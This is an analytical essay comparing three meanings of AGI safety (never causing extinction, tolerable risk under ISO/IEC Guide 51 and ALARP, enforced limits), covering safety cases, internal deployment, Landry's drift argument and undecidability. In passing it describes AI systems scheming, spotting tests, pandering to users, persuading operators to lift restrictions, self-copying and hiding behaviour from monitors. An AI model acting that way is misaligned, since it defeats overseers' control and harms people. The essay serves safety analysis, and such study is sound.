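# What “safe” should mean for AGI: never causing extinction, acceptable risk, or enforced limits

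## What “safe” can mean, and what it takes to verify it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a hypothetical AI system that performs at least as well as people on all, or nearly all, cognitive tasks. Several companies aim to build one. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) traces worries about what such a machine might do from the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2002 that people might mistakenly give the first superintelligent machine goals that lead it to annihilate humankind. Anyone who builds an AGI will have to say whether it is safe, and "safe" has several meanings.

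Suppose a developer is about to switch on an AGI and makes three statements about it:

- It will never cause human extinction.
- Its risk of causing human extinction is acceptably low.
- These limits on it are enforced. (A list follows: no internet access, a cap on computing power, a working off switch.)

Each statement relies on a different definition of safety. Under an outcome-based definition, a system is safe if it never causes a named outcome, here human extinction. Under an acceptable-risk definition, a system is safe if its remaining risk is no greater than society accepts, which engineers also call "tolerable" risk. Under a constraint-based definition, a system is safe if adequate controls enforce stated limits on its behaviour. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed this last idea into a general theory of accidents.

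Any of these statements can be true while another is false. Suppose an AGI has a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction, but its developer runs it for decades and retires it without that happening. The system never caused extinction, yet hardly anyone would call a ten per cent chance acceptable. Or suppose that analysts put the risk at one in a billion, society accepts that risk, and the AGI then causes extinction. The analysts may still have been right about the number, because very unlikely events occasionally happen.

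An AGI can stay within its enforced limits and still kill people or pose too high a risk. The developer might keep it offline, hold it under its computing cap and maintain the off switch without a lapse, and the system might still talk an operator into building something lethal, because none of the limits covered persuasion. If the operator refused, people would live, but the risk would still have been too high. Limits can also fail when the risk is low. An AGI might get past its network restrictions and do no damage, because its training had left it with no inclination to hurt anyone.

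Researchers have not agreed on what “AI safety” covers as a field either. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) find that some organisations restrict it to catastrophic risks from future systems, while others treat it as a branch of safety engineering. They argue that it should include any work aimed at reducing harm from AI. Bengio and colleagues address the narrower question of when a given system is safe, and call an AI system safe when it is unlikely to cause harm, whether through misuse or malfunction. This is close to the acceptable-risk definition, but it does not specify how unlikely the harm must be.

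### Extinction, harm and risk

Human extinction means that no humans are left alive. Many writers on AI use the wider term “existential catastrophe”. Kasirzadeh, following the philosopher Toby Ord, takes it to include extinction and an “unrecoverable decline in humanity's potential to thrive”. If people survived under the permanent rule of machines, that would be an existential catastrophe but not extinction.

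The difference matters most for loss of control, a state in which people can no longer reliably constrain, correct or stop an AI system. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction. It could instead lead to anything from dystopias to the complete marginalisation of humanity. A developer could therefore keep the promise that its AI “will never cause extinction” even if people no longer had any say over the future.

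The word “cause” also needs care. Kasirzadeh contrasts a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligent system, with an accumulative one, in which many smaller AI-driven disruptions weaken institutions until a modest shock causes a collapse. It would be fairly clear which system was responsible for a takeover, but it might not be clear after a slow accumulation, and then it would be hard to hold anyone to a promise about what one particular system will never cause.

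The rest of the vocabulary is older than AI and comes largely from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who write safety standards. Harm is injury or damage to people, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk is the combination of a harm's probability and severity, and residual risk is the risk that remains after measures to reduce it. Engineers compare the residual risk with a risk acceptance criterion, the stated level above which nobody may use the system.

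*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) cites a report by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research that a training method could cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A scheming model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Somebody has to decide whether to accept the risk that remains after training, called residual risk.

People also use “risk” more loosely, to mean a bad event, its cause, its probability, or its probability multiplied by its severity. Kasirzadeh gives an example of the multiplication using a medical chatbot. If there is a 1% chance of bad advice and the average liability claim is $500,000, the expected cost is $5,000 per consultation. This calculation doesn't work for extinction because, as Feakins and colleagues observe, the severity would appear to be infinite, so even a negligible probability yields an infinite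 risk. One way around this is to consider only extinction. Severity then no longer varies, and a dispute about acceptable risk becomes a dispute about probability.

System-safety theory defines “hazard” more narrowly, as a state of the system that leads to a loss under worst-case surrounding conditions. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) applies this definition to AI coding agents working inside a frontier laboratory. One hazard it identifies is that the safeguards do not match the actual capabilities of the model in use. Inverting a hazard gives a safety constraint, a condition the system must always meet to stay out of the hazardous state. Here, the constraint is that the safeguards must always match or exceed what the model can do.

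### Verification and validation

Checking a statement about safety involves two tasks that are easily confused. Verification means showing that a system meets a stated requirement, while validation means finding out whether the requirement was the right one. NASA distinguishes them for its engineers with two questions: “Was the end product realized right?” and “Was the right end product realized?” One of its examples concerns a safety pin that must carry a red flag reading “Remove Before Flight”. Engineers can verify that requirement by looking at the pin, but to validate it they must find out whether a red flag actually stops a tired ground crew from leaving the pin in.

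Both jobs require a specification, a precise statement of what a system must or must not do, but a system can perfectly satisfy a bad specification. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot, which can learn to pander to users' opinions when its training rewards it for saying things they approve of. The paper links this type of behaviour to mental-health crises and suicide among users.

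Each of the developer's statements needs both verification and validation. To verify “these limits are enforced”, someone has to examine the controls and see whether they work. To validate it, someone has to ask what the list of limits leaves out, which in the example above was persuasion. “Acceptably low” can't be verified until somebody states a level, and choosing that level depends partly on what society will tolerate. “Never” needs no level, but verifying it before use would mean covering every situation the system will meet for as long as it or its effects last. Validating it would mean deciding whether survival is all that people want to protect.

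### Evidence available before use

NASA recognises four methods of verification: test, analysis, demonstration and inspection. A slightly different grouping is more useful for an AGI, because mathematical proof should be a separate category and much of what needs inspecting is the organisation around the machine.

Testing means running the system and observing what it does. In AI it includes red-teaming, in which people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour, and usually succeed. The Singapore AI Safety Institute cites a competition that produced more than 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 commercial AI systems. It also reports that models can now often detect when someone is testing them. A system that behaves well under test may therefore behave differently in use. Tests can show that a system has faults, but not that it has none. For extinction, testers can look for warning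 signs and dangerous abilities, but they cannot stage the event and count how often it occurs.

Analysis from theory means calculating what a system will do from a model of how it works. Engineers rely on it when they have no finished product to test, and it is only as good as the model. For loss of control, that model is poorly developed. Carlucci and colleagues considered the standard quantitative method, which splits a threat into steps, assigns each step a probability and combines the probabilities. They set it aside because there is no established way to split loss of control into steps, there are no past catastrophes to count, and tests of an AI system's propensities are too immature to provide the probabilities.

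A formal proof shows mathematically that a program, or a mathematical model of a system, satisfies a precise specification. It can cover every case the specification describes, which no finite set of tests can do. The Singapore AI Safety Institute considers such proofs useful for code that AI writes and for the software that contains an AI, and it hopes for assurances comparable to those for jet engines and nuclear reactors. As of July 2026, it judged that these methods could not give strong assurance about how frontier systems themselves behave.

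Inspecting controls means finding out who can stop the system, how quickly they would learn of trouble, and whether they would act. Carlucci and colleagues tried a version of this from the outside, using the safety frameworks that AI companies publish. They found four control actions with no named person or body to carry them out, including pausing or restricting a system and reporting incidents. They also questioned whether a monitoring delay of 30 minutes is short enough, given how fast a coding agent can make changes. The companies may well have better arrangements in private, but an outsider cannot confirm that. Inspectors can also examine the model itself through interpretability research, the study of what a model's internal computations represent. Some developers already use it to supplement their tests, though it is still unclear how much it adds to simpler methods.

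### Safety cases

No single piece of this evidence proves a system safe, so engineers assemble it into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the practice in 1965, and Feakins and colleagues list aviation, cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings among the fields that have since adopted it. A common layout has three layers, which *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) calls claims, arguments and evidence. The argument layer is easy to skip. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI example for linking evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, without arguing why that evidence is sufficient.

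A safety case for AI usually relies on one of a few kinds of argument, three of which appear in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). An inability argument is that the system cannot cause the harm. A control argument is that the system could cause the harm but safeguards prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but will not choose to. An AGI can by definition do nearly everything people can do with their minds, so inability will be hard to argue for many harms, and safety cases will tend to rely on control and trustworthiness. Some doubt remains in any safety case, even when each part is well supported.

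The safety case format does not settle which definition of safety to use. The words “acceptably safe” suggest acceptable risk, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute describes safety cases in those terms. But the top claim in the sample case by Feakins and colleagues is about an outcome, namely that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact. A control argument, by contrast, is largely a claim about enforced limits.

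They also complain that AI developers leave the safety case until the end, when they have tested a finished model and found nothing wrong. They argue that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because the test flights didn't crash. A proper safety case starts with the design and is maintained until the system goes out of service.

### What counts as deployment

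A promise to show safety “before deployment” depends on when deployment begins. Bengio and colleagues define it as putting a system into operational use, and the first users are often the developer's own staff. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, call this stage internal deployment, when the system is working and producing value only inside the organisation that built it.

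Internal use of an AI system can be more dangerous than public release. Public chatbots have content filters and are trained to refuse harmful requests, but Kwon and Casper write that researchers inside the company often work with “helpful-only” versions that comply with any request, and that an internal system may read the company's private code, run programs on its servers and launch the training of other models. Such a system can affect the world long before customers use it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that the most advanced systems will be used first inside the companies that build them, and finds that most existing uses of the word “deploy” can be read to cover more than public release. In an AGI safety goal, “before deployment” therefore has to mean before the first operational use by anyone, including employees. Even that may be too late for some purposes, since testing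 a system requires running it, and some developers are considering safety cases that they would complete before training starts.

In December 2026, these are practical matters. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has said that AI writes about 90% of its code. By July, the Singapore AI Safety Institute had reported that leading developers increasingly use AI to oversee other AI, including in safety evaluations. Kwon and Casper record that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expects a “true automated AI researcher” by March 2028, to be used first at OpenAI.

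## Never causing extinction: the definition of “long-term AGI safety”

“It will never cause human extinction” is the strongest of the developer's three statements. In *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, Remmelt Ellen makes it more precise by defining an AGI as safe if the conditions on Earth that its operation changes stay within the range humans need to survive. He calls this a minimum threshold, and it has to hold over the “long term”, which means forever in theory and over a thousand years in practice. Ellen takes much of his reasoning from the philosopher Forrest Landry, and both believe that no AGI can meet the definition.

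Strictly, the definition is about whether Earth stays habitable, which differs slightly from whether people survive. An AGI that killed everyone with drones would leave the air breathable, and would fail to meet the definition only if “conditions” includes the drones. An AGI that ruined Earth after people had settled elsewhere would fail to meet it without causing extinction. For now, the two criteria nearly always give the same result because people live on Earth.

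Ellen also uses “AGI” in a particular sense, to mean an AI that acts in many domains and always has the potential to modify itself, where nobody can determine whether its builders fully fixed its aims. The usual definition requires only that an AI match people's cognitive abilities, so a model that never changes after training and runs in a rented data centre could qualify. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, a short statement of the theory behind the argument, narrows the claim to machines that form a fully self-sufficient ecosystem and persist over time. Even if the argument is sound, it does not cover an AGI that still depends on people for power, repairs and spare parts.

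### The argument that no AGI can meet the definition

*What if Alignment is Not Enough?*, a summary that Ellen helped to edit, sets out the argument in nine steps. A condensed version runs:

1. An AGI maintains and modifies itself. It learns new code, replaces its hardware and connects its parts in new ways.
2. No system, however intelligent, can sense, predict and correct every effect that its parts have on the world.
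3. Some of the changes that slip through will happen to help the parts that carry them to last, spread or multiply.
4. Natural selection favours those parts over the parts that serve the AGI's original goals.
5. Holding this selection back for good takes more control than any system can have.
6. Machines and living things need different physical conditions.
7. Machines that sustain themselves will outcompete living things.

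The conclusion is that any AGI will eventually change the Earth until people cannot live on it, whatever goals its builders gave it and even if it doesn't want to harm anyone. The argument treats the AGI as a population of parts. The summary compares the process to cancer, in which the immune system suppresses most cancerous cells, but some resist it and kill the body they depend on.

Premise 6 is based on chemistry. *On the possibility of impossibility of AGI Long-Term Safety*, a lay summary of Landry's work, says that carbon reactions generally occur between −100 and 500 °C and silica reactions between 500 and 3,000 °C. Machines would also do better without oxygen, which rusts them. Landry concludes that people could survive only behind a barrier between the two environments. A single pinhole would let machines through to multiply, so the barrier would have to stay perfect forever. Only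 the machines would be strong enough to maintain it, and they would have no reason to, because they could supply any labour or ideas better than people could.

A reader named Linda objected that this last step only restates the ordinary alignment problem of giving an AI goals that match what people want. Machines that don't care about people won't protect them for profit, Linda argued, but designers might be able to make machines that do care. The reply was that alignment ultimately depends on a shared metabolism, so machines and people must diverge. The barrier version therefore relies on premise 5's claim that physical needs eventually override designed goals.

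### Objections and replies

Several people in the discussion under *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* named premise 5 as the main crux. The argument for it is that a controller measures only part of the world, simulates what will happen, compares the result with its goals and makes corrections, while selection acts on every physical effect that helps a part to persist, whether or not anyone measured it. *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* contrasts the pressure of a gas, which is easy to predict because the random motions of its atoms average out, with the paths of three bodies orbiting one another, which are hard to predict because small errors in the model grow exponentially. If an AGI's effects on the Earth are more like the three bodies, it cannot predict them for long.

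But control doesn't always need long-range prediction. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C without forecasting the weather. An AGI might likewise monitor the temperature, air and water, and correct them when they drift. Defenders of the argument answer that people depend on too many other conditions for anyone to list in advance.

A more technical objection is that error correction lets engineers build reliable systems out of unreliable parts. In the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, the futurist Anders Sandberg says people warned the mathematician John von Neumann that a bigger computer would always be broken. Von Neumann's answer was to replace each logic gate with three and take a majority vote. If each gate fails independently 1% of the time and the vote itself never fails, at least two of the three gates fail about 0.03% of the time, and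 a second layer of voting cuts this to roughly 3 in 10 million. Sandberg finds Landry's argument interesting but doesn't accept it as it stands. He thinks much depends on who runs the machines and what goals guide them, and he expects intelligent planning to shape the long run more than natural selection does.

Defenders reply that voting works when everybody knows what an error is. A flipped bit is plainly an error, but a network of factories that keeps rewriting its own code has no fixed reference copy, and a change that slowly poisons people may look like an improvement. Voting also requires failures to be independent, and three copies of the same neural network share the same flaws. These are good reasons to doubt that von Neumann's trick solves the problem, but they don't show that every other kind of correction must fail.

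Another commenter denied that small errors have to compound. They argued that people run complex systems at very low failure rates by operating them below their limits and keeping backups, and that a more intelligent operator should do even better. A defender of the argument pointed to the Boeing aircraft that lost a door in flight after two earlier crashes had given the company and its regulator strong reason to tighten their controls. This example shows that control can fail even when people are trying hard, but Premise 5 requires that control inevitably fail, and on a scale that kills everyone.

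Some readers suspected that the argument relied on infinite time, in which everything possible eventually happens. The summary's author replied that it does not, and Landry has estimated that the process would take less than 500 years. The timescale matters because a process that took a billion years would violate the “for ever” version of the definition but not the thousand-year version.

One reader accepted the argument for the sake of discussion but concluded that an AGI that cared about people would work out, as Landry did, that it was going to drift, and would shut itself down first. The reply was that the AGI might have other goals, such as building successors, and would not want to die. But this reply makes the outcome depend on what the AGI wants, which premise 5 was supposed to make irrelevant.

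A reader who asked for a link to the proof of premise 5 received a long plea for patience with an unfamiliar kind of reasoning. The summary argues only that the theory is plausible. The selection pressure it describes may well be real, but the claim that this pressure must prevail is a conjecture until someone publishes a derivation that others can check.

### The arithmetic of “never”

Suppose instead that there is no inevitable drift and an AGI simply carries some risk each year. Let p₁ be the probability that it causes extinction in the first year, p₂ the probability that it does so in the second year if people survived the first, and so on. The probability that it never causes extinction is

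P = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) × …

with one factor for every year, without end. If each yearly risk is below 1, P is above zero exactly when the yearly risks add up to a finite total. When the risks are small, P is close to e raised to the power of minus that total. A constant risk always has an infinite total, however small it is, so it makes extinction certain in the end.

The table compares a constant risk with two risks that start at 1% and fall.

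| Yearly risk | Chance of extinction within 1,000 years | Within 100 million years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 1 in 100 million | 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | 63% | 100% |
| 1% in year 1, then 1% divided by the number of the year | 7% | 17% | 100% |
| 1% in year 1, then halving every year | 2% | 2% | 2% |

In the middle row, the risk falls every year and approaches zero, yet extinction is still certain, because the risk falls so slowly that the yearly risks add up to infinity. When the risk halves every year, the yearly risks add up to 2%, and humanity has about a 98% chance of surviving for ever.

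Which of these systems is safer also depends on which of Ellen's two time horizons is used. Over a thousand years, the constant risk is about 2,000 times smaller than the halving risk. Over unlimited time, the constant risk eventually causes extinction, while the halving risk probably doesn't. Somebody choosing between two AGIs would have to know which meaning of “long term” applies, and most people would surely care more about the next thousand years.

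*Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) describes a way to make a risk fall fast enough, in which something keeps copies of itself and replaces each copy it loses. If each copy has a probability µ of being destroyed in a given period, and the copies fail independently, the probability of losing all N in the same period is µ to the power N. With a fixed number of copies, this risk stays constant and is eventually fatal. But the number of copies needs to grow only as fast as the logarithm of time. If µ is 10%, for example, it is enough to add one copy each time the elapsed time grows fivefold, which means eight extra copies in the first million periods.

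Keeping copies does not protect against common-mode risks, which destroy every copy at once. Sandberg and Armstrong expect such risks to dominate in reality, and if they never shrink towards zero, indefinite survival is impossible. A powerful AGI could be a common-mode risk for humanity. Settlements on several planets would protect people from a local disaster, but they might give little protection from an AGI that runs every settlement.

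### Why no procedure can decide harm for every program

Landry's argument also draws on computability theory, the study of which questions a program can answer. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) contains the best-known computability result about AI. It builds on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly tell, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop.

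A perfect harm checker would take any program and any input and always answer correctly whether running the program will harm people. For any program T, we can build a larger program, which Alfonseca and colleagues call HaltHarm, that first runs T in isolation, where T can't affect anyone, and then does something harmful. If T never stops, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step. We could therefore find out whether any program T stops by asking the checker whether HaltHarm is harmful. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every T, so a perfect harm checker cannot exist. By a more general result, Rice's theorem, the same is true of a perfect checker for any property of programs' behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

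As Roman Yampolskiy notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), the proof holds only for arbitrary programs. Many particular programs are easy to judge, such as one that prints “hello” and stops. The theorem rules out only a checker that correctly labels every program “harmless” or “harmful”. A developer could still use one that sometimes answers “don't know”, and refuse to run any program that gets that answer.

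The paper's example supports this. A busy beaver is the simple machine of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops, and no procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. Alfonseca and colleagues reported about 40 five-state machines whose behaviour nobody had settled. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof, even though the general problem remains undecidable.

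Alfonseca and colleagues acknowledge that formal verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those for train scheduling. They doubt that a superintelligence could be one of them, because it would have powerful sensors and take the state of the whole world as its input. They also assume that it can simulate any other program and that its instructions include at least one that harms people. Their result depends heavily on that assumption. A machine that will run any program it receives, including one that ends in a harmful act, is obviously unsafe. A developer would try to build an AGI that refuses such programs, or put controls around it that block the harmful act. Verifying the refusal or the controls may be extremely hard, but the theorem doesn't imply that it is impossible.

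Undecidability also depends on unlimited time and memory. A real computer has finite memory and can take only finitely many steps in a thousand years, so a big enough simulation could in principle determine everything it will compute in that time for a given input. In practice the simulation would be far too large, and it would need a model of the world to determine which outputs hurt people. These are engineering and scientific obstacles, and undecidability adds little to them.

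### What counts as “causing” extinction

If an asteroid were heading for Earth and an AGI could deflect it but did nothing, the AGI would still count as safe under Ellen's definition, which covers only conditions that the AGI's operation changes. Isaac Asimov's fictional “zeroth law” of robotics, by contrast, forbids a robot to let humanity come to harm “through inaction”. This would make rescue part of the safety requirement, so a developer would have to show that the AGI can stop every threat to humanity, including threats that nobody has thought of. Ellen's definition is more workable, although an AGI could meet it and still let everyone die.

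Misuse is harder to classify. Suppose a group asks an AGI to design a virus, then makes and releases it. The group intended the deaths, but there would have been no virus without the AGI. If a cause is any factor without which the disaster would not have happened, the AGI caused it, but so did the makers of the laboratory equipment. If only the last free decision in the chain counts as the cause, the AGI did not cause it, and a developer could sell a system that helps anyone end the world and still call it safe. A sensible rule lies somewhere in between. It might count the AGI as a cause if it substantially raised the probability of the disaster in a way that its developer could have foreseen. How much is substantial is a question about acceptable risk.

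A useless system trivially meets this definition. A computer with no power supply will never cause extinction, and neither will an AGI in a sealed room that nobody consults. This isn't a serious fault, since a parked car is also safe. But a safety goal should say what the system is for, or the easiest way to meet it will be to build nothing of value. Landry and Ellen would be content with that, since they think people should not build AGI at all.

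The definition can also rule out a system that makes extinction less likely overall. Suppose humanity faces a 10 in 100,000 chance of extinction this century from other causes, and an AGI cuts this to 1 in 100,000 but adds a risk of 2 in 100,000 of its own. The total risk falls to 3 in 100,000, but the definition counts only the 2 that the AGI adds. There may be good reasons to treat the two kinds of risk differently, since people choose to build an AGI but don't choose to face asteroids. The definition, however, excludes the other risks without giving an argument for doing so.

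### Incoherent, unachievable or uncheckable

“Never causes extinction” might be a bad definition because it makes no sense, because no AGI could satisfy it, or because nobody could tell in advance whether an AGI does.

The definition does make sense. Once someone decides what counts as causing extinction, any given AGI either will or won't ever cause it, and the arithmetic gives a definite probability that it never will.

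Whether an AGI can meet this definition depends on what “never” means. If “never” means that the probability of extinction is exactly zero, no AGI with much power over the world can meet the definition. If it means only that extinction doesn't happen, an AGI could meet the definition, as long as the yearly risks shrink fast enough or people switch the system off in time. Ellen and Landry's argument would rule this out for self-sufficient machines if premise 5 were true, but they haven't established that it is.

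Nobody can check before deployment whether an AGI meets this definition, and that is the objection that holds up. Mathematicians can prove that a program will never enter a forbidden state, however long it runs, so the word “never” is not itself the obstacle. But a proof about extinction would also need an accurate model of everything the AGI might affect. It would have to limit the sum of all future yearly risks, including those from versions that the AGI has not yet built.

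Experience can't fill the gap, because nobody can repeat the test. Aircraft engineers learn from crashes and fix the next aircraft, but after an extinction nobody would be left to do that. Survivors also learn less than they might expect, since people can only ever look back on a history without extinction. They would have no extinction on record whether the risk of switching on an AGI had been one in two or one in a billion. They could learn something from near misses and smaller accidents, but tests of ordinary length cannot establish risks as low as those in the table.

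Ellen's thousand-year version has the same problem in practice, because a developer would have to wait a thousand years to confirm it. "Never" can still serve as an aim, but to decide whether to switch an AGI on, people need a claim they can assess beforehand, such as an enforced limit on the system or a cap on the probability of extinction over a stated period. Proposed caps run as high as fifty per cent.

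## Freedom from unacceptable risk: ISO/IEC Guide 51

A cap on the probability of extinction is an acceptable-risk definition of safety. One of the most widely used definitions of this kind comes from *Safety aspects*, known as Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish jointly.

### Three editions

The first edition, ISO/IEC's *Guidelines for the inclusion of safety aspects in standards* (1990), took its definition of safety from a 1986 guide to standards vocabulary. Its introduction separates evaluating a risk, the scientific task of estimating how probable and how severe the harm is, from judging safety. Judging safety means deciding whether that risk is acceptable, which depends on the society concerned. A scientist could therefore find that a type of ladder kills one user in a million without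 knowing whether it is safe.

| Edition | Definition of safety | What harm can affect |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | “freedom from unacceptable risk of harm” | people and property |
| 1999 | “freedom from unacceptable risk” | people, property and the environment |
| 2014 | “freedom from risk which is not tolerable” | people, property and the environment |

The new wordings barely changed the meaning of "safety". The 1999 edition could drop "of harm" because it already defined risk in terms of harm, and in 2014 ISO/IEC added a note that "acceptable" and "tolerable" mean the same thing. The definition of harm changed more. ISO/IEC added the environment in 1999 and stopped limiting injury to "physical" injury in 2014.

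ISO/IEC opened a review of the 2014 edition in October 2024 and confirmed it in July 2025, so the 2014 definition still stands.

### What the 2014 edition asks for

ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level that people accept "in a given context based on the current values of society". Context matters because employers can train factory workers to handle a dangerous machine, whereas families use appliances such as toasters without training. The level also depends on cost, the product's purpose, and how much safety is achievable. The guide gives no numbers and no method for determining society's values.

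The assessor repeats a series of steps until the risk is tolerable. For an electric kettle, the assessor lists the people who will use it or be near it, including toddlers, and identifies its intended use, boiling water, and any easily predictable misuse, such as overfilling. The assessor then looks for hazards at every stage from installation to disposal, estimates the risk from each, and compares it with the tolerable level. If the risk of scalding is too high, the designer changes the kettle and the assessor starts again.

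The designer has to try changes in a fixed order: safer design, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. For the kettle, this might mean a double wall that keeps the outside cool, then a switch that cuts the power when the kettle boils dry, then a warning in the leaflet. ISO/IEC puts design first because built-in features tend to keep working, but guards can fail and people may not follow instructions.

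In Clause 4 of the guide, ISO/IEC warns that the public often takes “safe” to mean protected from all hazards, and advises writers to name the objective instead. For example, a “safety helmet” should be called a “protective helmet”. By the same reasoning, a “safe AGI” might become “an AGI whose operators can halt every copy within ten seconds”. That wording would also fit the guide's preference for measurable requirements, such as a vehicle's stopping distance at a given speed.

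The same clause describes being safe as being protected from “recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm”. This conflicts with the guide's formal definition. An AGI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone is unlikely to cause that harm, so it could count as safe under clause 4. It could still be unsafe under the formal definition, because risk includes severity as well as probability. The formal definition is better for extinction risks.

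### As low as reasonably practicable

The loop in Guide 51 stops once the risk is tolerable, but British law requires more. Under the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, employers must protect workers and the public “so far as is reasonably practicable”. Regulators usually describe this as reducing risk to a level that is “as low as reasonably practicable”, or ALARP.

The test comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the side of an unsupported roadway collapsed. The Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it requires are grossly disproportionate to the risk.

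Suppose a factory already meets every numerical limit on risk, and a new guard would have a one-in-ten chance of saving a life. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the guard is worth about £200,000. If it costs £100,000, the factory must fit it. The factory would probably have to fit it at £300,000 too, because it can refuse only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. At £20 million it could refuse. The law sets no exact ratio, but an employer who refuses may have to prove in court that doing more was not reasonably practicable.

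By the same calculation, cutting the chance that an AGI causes extinction by one in a million would save, on average, about 8,000 of the world's 8 billion people. At £2 million each, that is worth £16 billion. A developer could be well below an agreed limit on extinction risk and still have to pay £16 billion for a precaution that reduced the risk by that much.

This assumes that someone can estimate how much a precaution reduces the risk. British inspectors often avoid such estimates by asking whether an employer follows good practice in its industry. Nobody has long experience of running AGIs, so there is little good practice to compare a developer's precautions with.

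ISO/IEC Guide 51 is closer to ALARP than it appears from the loop, because it calls for a review of the tolerable level of risk when new technology makes further improvements affordable. But that review is only occasional, while the British duty applies to every employer all the time, whatever the tolerable level is.

### The loop applied to an AGI

Suppose a developer runs the 2014 loop on an AGI before switching it on:

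1. The developer lists everyone the system could affect. For extinction, that means all 8 billion people, many of whom will never use it.
2. It states the intended use and the foreseeable misuse. The intended use might be almost any intellectual work. Foreseeable misuse would include somebody asking for help with a biological weapon, or stealing the model and removing its safeguards.
3. It looks for hazards at every stage. The AGI might talk a tester into lifting a restriction, or copy itself to another company's servers. Even disposal could go wrong, if someone kept a copy.
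4. It estimates the risk. Everyone is exposed, so the probability depends on whether people lose control and whether they then fail to regain it in time. If the chance of losing control is 1 in 100, and the chance that this leads to extinction is 1 in 50, the risk is 1 in 5,000.
5. It compares 1 in 5,000 with the tolerable level and, if the risk is too high, changes the system and starts again.

The order of measures makes good sense for an AGI. A safer design might be a narrower system that lacks some dangerous ability. Guards would include network restrictions, monitoring and an off switch, and a usage policy would count as information for users. An AGI might try to get round its guards, which a circular saw can't do, and this is a further reason to put design first.

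ISO/IEC also warns that a measure against one risk can create another. For example, if a developer trained an AGI until its monitor stopped raising alarms, the AGI might have learned to hide its bad behaviour rather than stop it.

Steps 3 and 4 are the hardest. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) gives the example of a system that misreads a "slow down" sign in fog. An engineer can anticipate that hazard and test for it because the system has one job. Habli argues that this kind of analysis is much harder for general-purpose AI, whose developers often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose. It would be especially hard for an AGI, which would be an extreme case of general-purpose AI.

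Guide 51 requires the assessor to include reasonably foreseeable hazards, so the developer is also responsible for dangers it should have noticed. This partly prevents a developer from making an AGI count as safer by not looking for hazards, as it could if safety meant protection from “recognized” hazards only. The assessor still cannot list dangers that no one could have foreseen.

There is little evidence on which to base the estimate in step 4 for an AGI. ISO/IEC Guide 51 suggests comparing a product with similar ones, but no product is much like an AGI. The guide also warns that a lack of accidents does not necessarily mean that the risk is low, so an accident-free record wouldn't be enough either.

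### Who has to accept the risk

Guide 51 does not specify which society's values count. This hardly matters for kettles, because one country can ban a kettle that another allows. But if the country where an AGI is built accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction because it expects most of the profits, every other country has to bear that risk too.

Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, note that global governance efforts have not produced agreement on how much risk from AI is tolerable, and call for democratic deliberation on the question. Habli likewise thinks the people affected, or representatives they trust, should help decide. This is reasonable, but no existing body can accept a risk of extinction on behalf of everyone alive.

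Future people can't take part at all, and Guide 51 gives them little protection. Its definition of harm covers only injury and damage, which excludes never being born. By this measure, a disaster that killed everyone would be barely worse than one that left 10,000 survivors. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone is far greater than the difference between peace and killing 99%, because only extinction ends all future generations. A society that agreed with him could set a stricter limit, since its values help determine what is tolerable, but future people would still count only as much as living people wanted them to.

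ISO/IEC also expects tolerable levels of risk to change, which creates a difficulty for AGI. Drivers once accepted cars without seat belts, for example, but later generations did not. Society could revise the limit for AGI in response to near misses or new research, but not after an extinction. Tightening it later would help only if people could still withdraw the AGI, so it would be wise to start with a strict limit and relax it as evidence builds up.

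### When the estimate might be wrong

Suppose an analysis puts the risk of extinction at one in a billion. Hansson (2006) argues in *Safe Design* that a low estimate is not enough to make a design safe, because the estimate may be wrong.

Hansson imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The calculated risk of sinking is so low that lifeboats would cost over a billion dollars for each life they saved, so on an economic analysis they should be left out. An ALARP calculation using the same figures would give the same result. Hansson thinks a good engineer would include the lifeboats anyway, because a mistake in the calculation could be disastrous. The Titanic had lifeboats for only about half the people on board because people believed it could not sink.

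The possibility of a mistake can dominate the risk. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the one-in-a-billion analysis is badly wrong, and that the risk would then be 1 in 100. The overall risk is

(0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (0.01 × 1/100) ≈ 1/10,000

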